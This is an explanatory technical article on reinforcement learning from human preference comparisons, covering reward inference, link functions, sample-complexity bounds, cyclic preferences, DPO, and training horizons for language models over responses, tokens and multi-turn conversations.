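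If designers can influence people's judgments, they can try to make those judgments fit the algorithm. Knox and colleagues suggest using the interface or training to encourage labelers to judge by regret. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about an agent's known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle. They also suggest showing videos of the agent's current behaviour between rounds of training, so that labelers can update their expectations as it improves. Their experiment showed only one video, before the first comparison.

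## How does training on preferences differ from maximising a known reward?

An agent can train on rewards learned from comparisons much as it would on a known reward. The differences come from turning comparisons into rewards. Comparisons show which of two runs is better more easily than how much better it is, and they are least informative when the runs differ greatly. Some preferences do not fit any reward, and the learned reward may be wrong in situations that labelers never saw.

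### Turning comparisons into reward labels

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes an interface between labelers and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm queries the interface for the reward of a trajectory and gets a number back, as it would from an environment.

1. A random policy runs once. The interface stores this trajectory as a fixed reference, $\tau_0$, and starts with a set of all the reward functions it considers possible.
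2. When the algorithm asks about a trajectory $\tau$, the interface calculates how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$ according to each reward function in the set.
3. If the results nearly agree, the interface returns one of them and asks nobody.
4. If they disagree, labelers compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface converts the share who prefer $\tau$ into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a share of 73% means a difference of 1.
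5. The interface removes the reward functions that fit the answers badly and waits for the next request.

Every reward is relative to $\tau_0$, so the overall level remains unknown, which does no harm when all runs are equally long.

Wang and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward, it finds a nearly optimal policy in as many interactions with the environment as it would need with the true reward. This is because labelers judge only trajectories that the algorithm produces anyway. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the possible reward functions are, not on how long the agent trains.

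Simpler arrangements lose one of these advantages. If labelers judge every trajectory, their work grows with the length of training and the agent has to wait for their answers. If the system learns the whole reward first, it must explore the environment to find trajectories worth comparing, which can be as hard as the original problem. Christiano and colleagues' system resembles the interface because it shows labelers clips on which its three reward models disagree, but three neural networks only crudely approximate the set of all reward functions that fit the answers.

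The interface saves interaction but not computing time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) ran the standard Q-learning algorithm on a tiny two-step problem. The algorithm took 1.1 seconds with the true reward and 5.9 seconds with the interface.

The guarantee also assumes that repeated answers about the same pair of trajectories are independent. In theory, labelers could then give several answers at once by ranking a list containing multiple copies of both trajectories. Wang and colleagues doubt this would work, because a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently. Asking one person the same question a hundred times raises the same doubt, so in practice the answers would have to come from many people.

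### Order without strength

An agent with a known reward can calculate whether a risk is worth taking. Comparisons of outcomes don't always provide enough information to do this, even when they contain no errors. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking on average if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet the outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases.

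Knox and colleagues relate this to the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A ranking of outcomes shows only their order. To find out how much better one outcome is than another, we need to know which risks a person would accept to get it.

The Bradley-Terry model infers this information from how often labelers disagree. If we divide all the rewards in the gamble by ten, the loss is 1 and the prize is 0.9 or 1.1. The model then predicts that labelers prefer the prize to the safe option 71% of the time if the prize is 0.9 and 75% of the time if it is 1.1. Several hundred answers are enough to tell the two prizes apart. With the original rewards, only about one answer in 8,100 would favour the safe option over a prize of 9, and one in 60,000 over a prize of 11, so telling them apart would take tens of thousands of answers.

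Disagreement among labelers reveals how strongly they prefer one outcome to another only if we know the link function, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability. Wang and colleagues prove this with three outcomes, A, B and C. Labelers prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these numbers, but a straight line that becomes less steep at a difference of 0.3 fits them equally well. The agent must choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of A and a 39% chance of C. B has the higher expected reward under the logistic curve, while the gamble has the higher expected reward under the other link function.

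| | Logistic curve | Bent line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Reward of B | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of C | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Average reward of the gamble | −0.024 | 0.005 |
| Best choice | B | Gamble |

The paper prints the chances of A and C the other way round. This is apparently a mistake, because B would then be the best choice in both columns.

The link function is hard to check because it describes something nobody observes directly. Zhang and Ying explain that in the usual account, each person's liking for an option is the sum of a value that everyone shares and a personal part that varies at random. Assuming a normal distribution for the personal part gives the probit model, and assuming a Gumbel distribution gives the Bradley-Terry model. They write that both models are often accurate when the options are close in value. When one option is far better, the models give very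 different estimates of how rare disagreement should be, and this uncertainty affects any algorithm that relies on rare disagreements.

Labelers can also reveal the strength of their preferences without making mistakes if they compare several runs at a time. Zhang and colleagues ask which of two batches of trajectories has the higher average reward. In the gamble, a labeler might compare a batch of one win and one loss with a batch of two safe outcomes. The win and the loss add up to +1 if the prize is 11 and −1 if it is 9, so the labeler's choice shows whether the gamble is worth taking, without a link function.

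Batches have to be large enough for the action with the higher average reward to win most comparisons. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 10 with a 10% chance and 0.9 otherwise, an average of 1.81. If labelers compare single runs, the certain reward wins 90% of the time. In batches of seven, the risky action wins about 52% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one run gets the 10. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on a problem of this kind, the agent settled on the worse policy with batches of two or four and found the best one with larger batches. But larger batches take longer to watch, and a program made the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can judge averages.

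### The cost of comparing long runs

Long runs make it harder to infer how much better one run is than another from how often labelers disagree. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the returns of two runs of $H$ steps can differ by as much as $H$. With $H=10$, labelers prefer a run that is better by 9 with probability 99.988%, and one that is better by 10 with probability 99.995%. Any method that infers rewards from these preferences has to recover the difference between 9 and 10 from almost identical preference rates.

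How easily it can do so depends on the slope of the link function. For the logistic function, the smallest slope between $-H$ and $H$ is

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{-H}}{(1+e^{-H})^2}\approx e^{-H}$$

If the reward is off by $g$, the share of labelers who prefer a run may change by only about $\alpha g$. To detect a change that small, the interface needs a number of answers proportional to $1/(\alpha g)^2$. Wang and colleagues' limit on total comparisons therefore contains the factor $1/\alpha^2$, which grows extremely fast with $H$.

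| Steps per run ($H$) | Smallest slope ($\alpha$) | Factor ($1/\alpha^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | $5\times10^8$ |
| 20 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | $2\times10^{17}$ |

This is a worst-case upper bound, so that many comparisons are enough, but an agent may need fewer. It assumes that the two runs in every comparison are as different as possible. For runs of similar quality, the slope is close to 1/4 and the factor is only about 16.

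The factor also depends on the range of returns, not directly on the number of steps. If the rewards in a thousand-step run never add up to more than 1, the factor is 26. It is also 26 if labelers compare single steps, however long the agent trains. The factor's exponential growth is therefore a reason to show labelers short segments rather than to shorten training.

### Attempts to remove the exponential cost

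Wang and colleagues conjectured that a better analysis could replace the smallest slope with the slope at the comparisons an algorithm actually makes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the choice of comparisons is also part of the problem. Many algorithms compare each new response from a language model with one from a fixed and usually worse model. As the new model improves, it wins almost every comparison, even when its responses are still far from the best. Wang and colleagues' interface has the same weakness because it compares everything with a run of a random policy.

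Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent from time to time. It trains a model against a fixed opponent for a number of rounds, then makes the trained model the next opponent and starts again. This keeps the comparisons close enough to be informative. If a response beats its opponent by a reward of at most 1, they show that

$$r(y^*)-r(y)\le 20\,R_{\max}\big(P[y^*\succ y']-P[y\succ y']\big)$$

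Here $y$ is the response, $y'$ the opponent's response, $y^*$ the best possible response, and $R_{\max}$ the range of rewards. The left side is the gap in reward between $y$ and $y^*$. The right side grows in proportion to $R_{\max}$, whereas earlier results had a factor of about $e^{R_{\max}}$. Chen and colleagues report that the number of samples SE-POPO needs grows only polynomially with $R_{\max}$. Their setting is a language model that answers a prompt once, so the result doesn't directly cover a robot that takes many steps with uncertain outcomes.

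Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, also study single decisions. Their algorithm chooses both options of a pair together, favouring options that look good and whose difference in value is uncertain. In their calculation of the reward lost while learning, the main term grows with the square root of the number of comparisons and depends only on the slope near the best options, where the logistic curve is steep. They conclude that comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct rewards. However, a smaller term still contains an exponential factor, which exceeds 22,000 when rewards lie between −5 and 5, so learning could still be slow at first.

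There may be a price for removing the factor completely. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a bound without it, but the loss grows faster with the number of rounds $T$. The rate is

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With $\beta=1$, the loss grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of the usual $T^{1/2}$. After a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, leaving other factors aside. The paper conjectures that any method without the exponential factor has to learn more slowly in this way.

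For comparisons of whole trajectories, part of the penalty remains. The bound in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains an extra factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope. If returns can differ by 10, this factor is about 148. It applies to the reward lost during learning, so we can't compare it directly with the factor of $5\times10^8$ in Wang and colleagues' limit on the number of comparisons.

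### Finite episodes and discounting in the theory

Most of these guarantees for agents that take many steps assume that every episode lasts $H$ steps. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes this too, along with a known link function. With a fixed $H$, returns are finite and people can compare complete runs. The proofs therefore don't cover the case where people judge short segments and the agent trains without end.

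Discounting lets the theory cover endless tasks, but it does so by cutting them into finite pieces. Zhang and colleagues divide time into frames and treat each frame as an episode. Up to a constant factor, the length of a frame is

$$H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss that the designer is willing to accept. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a frame has about 1,150 steps. Rewards after that point have so little weight that even the largest possible rewards would add only about 0.001 to the discounted total. The agent can run forever, but labelers in this method compare batches of trajectories that can each be as long as a frame.

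Discounting also limits how much the returns of two runs can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is 10, so the worst-case factor for the logistic function would be the same as for a ten-step episode, even if the run never ended. With $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 100, and comparing whole runs could provide almost no information in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that labelers always recognise the better batch.

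### When preferences form a cycle

A reward puts all options on one scale, so if A has a higher reward than B, and B than C, then A must have a higher reward than C. People's preferences don't always follow this rule, as Wang and colleagues note, citing experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky. A group's combined preferences can break it even if each member's preferences are consistent.

Suppose 40% of labelers rank three policies for a household robot in the order A, B, C, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 20% rank them B, C, A. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce these majorities.

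A Bradley-Terry model still fits scores to the answers. If each pair appears equally often, A gets the highest score because it wins the most comparisons overall. The model predicts that 57% of labelers prefer A to C, when only 40% do. An agent that maximises the learned reward always gives answer A, although most labelers prefer C to A.

Wang and colleagues propose a different goal for such cases, the von Neumann winner. This is a policy, usually a random mixture, that people prefer to any other policy at least half the time, counting ties as half. Here the robot should follow A in 20% of runs, B in 20% and C in 60%. Against a robot that always follows A, people prefer the mixture with probability

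$$0.2\times0.5+0.2\times0.2+0.6\times0.6=0.5$$

The results against B and C are the same. A von Neumann winner always exists, whether or not the preferences form a cycle.

Wang and colleagues find the von Neumann winner by having two learning algorithms compete. If people care only about the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, each algorithm controls its own copy of the robot. When both robots finish, a labeler compares the kitchens. The preferred robot gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. As the algorithms learn to beat each other, their average behaviour approaches the von Neumann winner. The labeler can't compare the runs until both have ended, so the method still needs finite recordings even without a reward function.

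Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. A preference model takes two responses and predicts which one people would choose, instead of giving each response a score. The goal of training is a language model whose responses no competitor can beat more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) presents one algorithm for finding it.

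The option that wins the most comparisons may not earn the most reward, even when the preferences contain no cycle. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a certain reward of 1 wins 90% of single-run comparisons against a risky action that earns 1.81 on average, so the certain reward is the von Neumann winner. According to Wang and colleagues, the two goals agree when a reward explains the preferences and actions have no random results.

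### Learning without a separate reward model

Some methods still assume that a reward explains people's choices but never train a separate model of it. Zhang and Ying's method, for example, uses comparisons to estimate whether a small change improved the policy. The best known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models.

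DPO starts from the usual goal in training language models, which is to get a high reward without moving too far from a reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the best policy for this goal is

$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The new model takes the reference model's probabilities and increases those of responses with a high reward. A small $\beta$ allows large changes. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the formula connects the policy to the reward, we can solve it for the reward. For two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels out:

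$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference, so DPO puts the right side into the usual loss and trains the language model itself to predict the labels. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.2 each, the new model gives them 0.4 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The difference in reward is then $0.5\ln2+0.5\ln2\approx0.69$, so the new model predicts that people prefer the first response with a probability of 2/3. If labelers prefer it more often than that, training increases its probability relative to the second.

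Zhang and Ying point out that this formula works only for single decisions or when actions have predictable results. Writing text has predictable results, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. A robot's actions, however, can succeed or fail by chance. If a robot does the same thing in the same situations in two runs but drops a cup in only one of them, the right side of the formula is 0, so DPO predicts that people will be indifferent between the runs, when in fact they prefer the one where the robot didn't drop the cup.

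Contrastive Preference Learning, which Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this problem by assuming that people judge by regret, so that bad luck doesn't count against a good decision. It uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the advantage of an action equals a constant $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. The method can therefore replace the advantages in the preference model with the policy's own probabilities:

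$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\text{logistic}\Big(\lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\pi(a^1_t|s^1_t)-\lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\pi(a^2_t|s^2_t)\Big)$$

Training on preferences raises the probability of the actions in preferred segments and lowers that of the actions in the others. It never adds up rewards beyond the end of a segment. If a tap is left open in one segment and the room floods later, reinforcement learning on a learned reward can trace the flood back to the tap, but training on preferences can't, so labelers have to foresee the flood when they compare segments.

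Zhang and colleagues see good reasons to avoid a reward model, since it can overfit the labels and give wrong scores to behaviour unlike anything in them. Their own method compares actions directly, working backwards from the last step of the task. On a test problem with only a handful of states, it did almost as well as Q-learning with the true reward and better than two methods that learned a reward first. This is little evidence of how it would perform on larger tasks, where an agent constantly meets situations for which nobody has compared its actions.

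### When the learned reward is incomplete

Christiano and colleagues compared training on preferences with training on a known reward, using standard tasks whose true reward they could hide from the agent. With 700 labels from people, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in the robotics tasks, though learned rewards made training less stable. With 1,400 labels from a program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to high reward later, which makes learning easier.

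People's judgments sometimes helped for the same reason. In the racing game Enduro, agents that explore at random rarely pass another car, so the true reward gives them little to learn from. Labelers preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. Results for the other Atari games were mixed. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on labels from a program never scored as well as those trained on the true reward.

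These results depended on new labels throughout training. With early labels alone, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score.

In Pong, a player gets a reward of 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, and the first to 21 points wins. The true reward therefore totals 21 for a 21–0 victory and 0 for an endless volley. A reward model that has learned only the penalty gives both 0, so the agent has no incentive to score, and neither more training nor a longer horizon would change that.

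Labels from later in training can correct the mistake. Once the agent has learned to keep the ball in play, labelers see clips of long volleys and can compare them with clips in which it scores.

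## What is the horizon when language models are trained on comparisons?

In the standard method, the horizon is one response. Labelers compare whole responses to the same prompt, the reward model gives each response a single score, and whatever the user writes next has no effect on training. The horizon is longer if counted in tokens, because the model writes a response one token at a time. Since 2024, several methods have extended the horizon to whole conversations. To train agents that act over many steps, developers rely heavily on outcomes that a program can check.

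### One score for a whole response

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) adapted Christiano and colleagues' method to GPT-2, an early language model. In two of the tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. Labelers picked the best of four continuations rather than two, to make better use of the time spent reading each excerpt. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive mood and 86% when it was vivid description.

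*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labelers compared two summaries at a time. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT. ChatGPT's developers later used the same training method with small changes. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into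 the same training step. This also saved computing time, since the reward model processed each response only once.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the system presented a random prompt, the language model responded, the reward model scored the response, and the episode ended. Researchers call a task with a single decision like this a bandit problem.

### Counting in responses or in tokens

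If a response counts as one action, the horizon is one step. Lambert points out that the next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on what the model has just written, so the model has nothing to plan for. In a real conversation, each response influences what the user writes next. Knox and colleagues observe that training on single responses amounts to using a discount factor of 0 across the turns of a conversation, a choice they call arbitrary. A segment with only one response contains nothing to discount, so the labels fit every discount factor equally well.

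If each token counts as an action, the horizon is the length of the response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes its training this way, with a discount factor of 1. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}\hat r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

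The first term of the reward penalises the model for choosing a token to which it now assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. The second is the reward model's score, which is added at the last token. The penalty keeps responses close to those that labelers have judged. When the researchers weakened it in the summary task, labelers at first liked the summaries more. With further training, labelers liked the summaries less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

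Suppose a response has three tokens with penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0, and the reward model gives it a score of 2. If each token is treated as an action, the rewards are −0.1, −0.2 and 2, which add up to 1.7. Treating the whole response as one action gives the same total, 2 minus 0.3, so both methods describe the same goal.

This works only because the discount factor between tokens is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the score of a 100-token response would be discounted to 37% of its value at the first token, and the score of a 300-token response to only 5%. The model could then increase its return by shortening good responses and lengthening bad ones.

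Although the score comes at the end, tokens get different amounts of credit. The usual algorithm also trains a value function, which predicts the final score from the text so far. If the prediction rises after a token, the algorithm makes that token more likely in similar contexts.

### Why a horizon of one token would fail

If a developer shortens the horizon to one token and changes nothing else, the first token in the example brings only a penalty of 0.1 and the second only a penalty of 0.2. The model can avoid both by writing exactly what the reference model would have written. Only the last token brings the score, so training would credit that token with the whole score and teach the model nothing about how the earlier tokens affected it.

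When responses vary in length, the last token is a marker that ends the text, so the model would learn only when to stop. Stopping earns the score of the text so far, while writing another token earns nothing, so the model would tend to stop as soon as its text had a positive score.

When the only reward comes at the end of a response, the horizon has to cover the whole response. With 300-token responses and a horizon of 100 tokens, for example, the score has no influence on the first 200 tokens.

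A horizon of one token makes sense if each token has its own reward. Labelers could mark the word "Rome" in a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower there, and training could make that word less likely at that point. Many factual errors can be pinned to specific words in this way, but other faults can't, such as leaving the main point out of a summary. Marking single words would also take labelers much longer than choosing between two responses.

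### What a one-response horizon leaves out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the best train to Vienna tomorrow without saying where they are. One response assumes they are in Budapest and lists the trains. The other asks where they are starting from. A labeler who sees only these responses may prefer the list, because it looks more helpful. But the person is in Prague, so the list is useless and they have to explain and ask again. After the question, the chatbot can give them exactly what they need. Suppose the responses earn these scores:

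| | List trains at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 1 | 0 |
| Second response | 0 | 3 |
| Whole conversation | 1 | 3 |

With a horizon of one response, the list scores 1 and the question scores 0, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73% of labelers prefer the list. Over the whole conversation, the question scores 3 and the list scores 1. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor between turns, the question is better whenever $3\gamma>1$, so the next turn needs to count for only a little over a third as much as the current one.

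*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) argues against judging turns separately. For example, a labeler can't know whether a chatbot was right to ask a clarifying question without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply. Similarly, a car dealer's very high opening price looks like a mistake on its own, but it can be part of a strategy that leads to a better sale.

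A labeler who looks ahead may still choose the clarifying question. The score then works as an advantage, and a horizon of one response does no harm. But the labeler has to guess the rest of the conversation. InstructGPT's developers had a similar problem, and stopped asking labelers whether a response was potentially harmful because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the response.

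Another solution is to reward the model directly for asking questions. *ICPO* (2026) mixes ordinary questions with deliberately incomplete ones. For an ordinary question, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For an incomplete one, it gets 1 if a second model classifies its response as one of five types, including asking for clarification, hedging and refusing. The horizon is still one response, but the designers have decided in advance what helps later. A pointless clarifying question gets the same reward as a useful one, because both are of the right type.

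Asking the right question doesn't guarantee a good answer either. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this by continuing the exchange after the question. A language model plays the user, supplies the missing information only if the chatbot asks for it, and then judges the final answer. The paper identifies answering after the clarification as the main bottleneck, which a reward that scores only the question can't improve.

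### Comparing whole conversations

Lang and colleagues instead compare complete conversations that start from the same prompt. In their main task, one language model plays a teacher explaining a topic to a student, played by another model. The teacher doesn't know at first whether the student learns best from discussion, lectures or practical activities. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences using written criteria for good teaching.

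They tested two ways of using these comparisons. The first fits a reward model that scores whole conversations. The second, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), extends Nash learning from human feedback to whole conversations. MTPO scores a response by how often the conversation that follows beats a rival conversation. The rival starts from the beginning, so even the best response available in a bad situation gets little credit if a better teacher would have avoided that situation.

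For comparison, they trained teachers on preferences between single responses, asking the judge to consider each response's effect on the whole conversation. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations to the second's. The results are for MTPO-τ, a version of MTPO that trains against a mixture of the current teacher and the original model.

| Methods compared | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
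|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation reward model against single responses | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against single responses | 72% | 93% or 95% |
| MTPO-τ against whole-conversation reward model | 71% | 86% |

The paper reports one of the comparisons in both directions, and the two figures add up to 102%, so one of them must be a misprint.

In another baseline, the system continued the conversation to its end after each of two responses, and the judge labeled which result was better. Although the judge saw the outcomes, the teacher trained with a reward model based on these labels did no better than the teacher trained with one based on the judge's predictions. A smaller judge model preferred the first teacher's conversations 48.5% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because they reflect what follows a response under the original teacher, and the teacher changes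 during training.

Another test of MTPO used a task with a known reward, in which a model playing a car dealer tries to get the highest price. An agent trained directly on the price averaged 58.4. MTPO averaged 58.6 with a preference model learned from comparisons, while an agent trained with a reward model learned from comparisons averaged 53.2. Preferences between whole conversations were therefore enough to match training on the known reward. However, a program generated these preferences from the prices using the Bradley-Terry model, and no people labeled conversations in either task, so the experiments don't show how well a person can compare two ten-turn lessons.

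### Starting again from the same point

A single score for a long conversation doesn't show which response made the difference. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a method called REFUEL. The method relies on restarting conversations at any point, which is possible because a language model needs only the text so far to continue.

REFUEL repeats these steps:

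1. The model talks to a simulated user, and the system picks a random turn.
2. The model writes two different responses at that turn.
3. Both conversations continue to the end, and a reward model scores each as a whole.
4. Training changes the probabilities of the two responses according to the difference between the scores.

If $s$ is the conversation up to the chosen turn, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, and $R$ and $R'$ are the final scores, the new model should satisfy

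$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|s)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y'|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'|s)}\right)\approx R-R'$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the model moves in one round. In the train example, asking first leads to a score of 3 and listing trains to a score of 1. With $\eta=0.5$, the odds of asking rather than listing should increase by a factor of $e^{0.5\times2}\approx2.7$. A single pair of conversations may be unrepresentative, because the user could have replied differently. Averaged over many pairs, though, the difference in scores equals the difference in the value of the two responses.

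REFUEL also addresses a mismatch between training and use. Developers often train a model only on the last response in stored conversations. Another model wrote the earlier responses, so the trained model never learns to continue from its own mistakes or questions.

Gao and colleagues tested both changes, a longer horizon and the model's own conversations, with REBEL, a single-response method that REFUEL builds on. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conversations of up to five turns. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with the original model's. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4 preferred the trained model.

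| Horizon | Conversation before the trained response | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of all five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last response | Stored | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last response | Model's own | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Rest of conversation | Stored | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Rest of conversation (REFUEL) | Model's own | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each change adds about two and a half points to the average, whether or not the other is made. The gains come in later turns, and REFUEL does worse than some alternatives in the first turn, as we would expect from a model that gives up some immediate approval for a better conversation. With 500 test conversations, each single-turn figure has a standard error of about two points, so the averages are better evidence than the individual turns.

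Gao and colleagues emphasise that their model beats the much larger Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations, where it leads by 57.2 to 53.0 on the fourth turn and by 58.6 to 55.4 on the fifth. Averaged over all five turns, the larger model leads by 61.2 to 56.6.

In a second experiment, the user's questions came from stored conversations and stayed the same whatever the model wrote. A clarifying question can't help because the user will never answer it. REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons on the same set of prompts, against 73.4% for the best alternative. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than getting information from the user, such as staying consistent with its own earlier answers.

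Comparing whole conversations extends the horizon from one response to five or ten. As with rankings of complete runs, though, the horizon can't exceed the longest conversation the judge has assessed.

### Rewards for each turn

Scoring every turn avoids this limit, as scoring every step does for a robot. *UserRL* (2025) trains agents in simulated environments that give a reward after each turn. In one version, each turn's training signal is its own reward plus the discounted rewards of later turns. With a discount factor of 0.8 per turn, the clarifying question in the train example gets $0+0.8\times3=2.4$, while listing trains gets 1. Another version gives every turn the same signal, whether the turn made progress or wasted time.

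*MUSE* (2026) uses scores for single turns to train a simulated user instead of an assistant. A reward model scores each of the simulated user's messages, and the conversation's score is the average of those scores. Averaging removes the problem of the unknown constant in the reward, since adding 1 to every message's score raises the average by 1 however long the conversation is.

But an average also changes what counts as a good conversation. A chatbot that solves a problem in two turns gets the same average as one that takes ten, if every turn scores 2. Neither an average nor a sum rewards the first chatbot for being quick unless the judge considers speed when scoring each turn.

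### Agents that act over many steps

Language models now also work as agents that search, call other programs and write code over many steps. A person who compares two runs of an agent may have to read hundreds of actions. For some tasks a program can check the result instead, for example by running tests on the finished code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on such checks, typically with a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise.

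An automated test can check code after two hundred edits as easily as after one. The reward can therefore cover a run too long for a labeler to sit through, and the agent can learn from the outcome without anyone judging the steps in between. The run still has to end, or at least reach a point where the test can check it. Tests also measure only what their designers thought of. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, so people's preferences remain useful for qualities that are difficult to test.

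The recipes Lambert describes combine the two kinds of reward in different ways. Tülu 3, a fully documented model from 2024, learned first from about a million instructions, then from about a million preference pairs, and finally from checked outcomes on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning consisted mainly of reasoning problems with checked answers, and a final stage added reward models for general preferences.

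In 2026, practice still varies widely between developers. Some train separate specialists, giving each further instruction and extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, and then combine them by training a final model to learn from all of them. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 uses nine specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before the specialists are combined.

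Lambert's overview of these recipes mentions no stage in which people compare whole runs of an agent. But he notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT or Claude learns from preferences over long runs.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, lists several methods that optimise whole conversations, including a version of DPO for multi-turn agent tasks. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, analyse how to add new comparisons to an existing collection. Their algorithm keeps track of which rewards and which rules of the environment are still plausible. It draws two of these possibilities at random, works out the best policy for each, runs both policies for $H$ steps and collects a judgement of which run is better. Where the possibilities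 still differ, the runs are likely to differ too, so the judgement provides new information.

Agnihotri and colleagues motivate their method with conversations, in which people often know whether they are satisfied only after several exchanges. But they tested it on simulated control tasks and image generation, and they note that developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches instead of asking for new ones during training. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work for an agent that spends hours writing code.

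An agent that deals with people also needs someone to talk to during training. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trained agents on airline and retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash playing the customer. The agents first imitated 1,580 recorded runs and then practised with the simulated customer. One of the training methods uses the customer's immediate reaction to what the agent has just done, without passing it back to earlier turns. These reactions arrive long before the task ends, but this signal would miss an early mistake that annoys the customer only five turns later.

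## Can comparisons train behaviour that outlasts what a person can watch?

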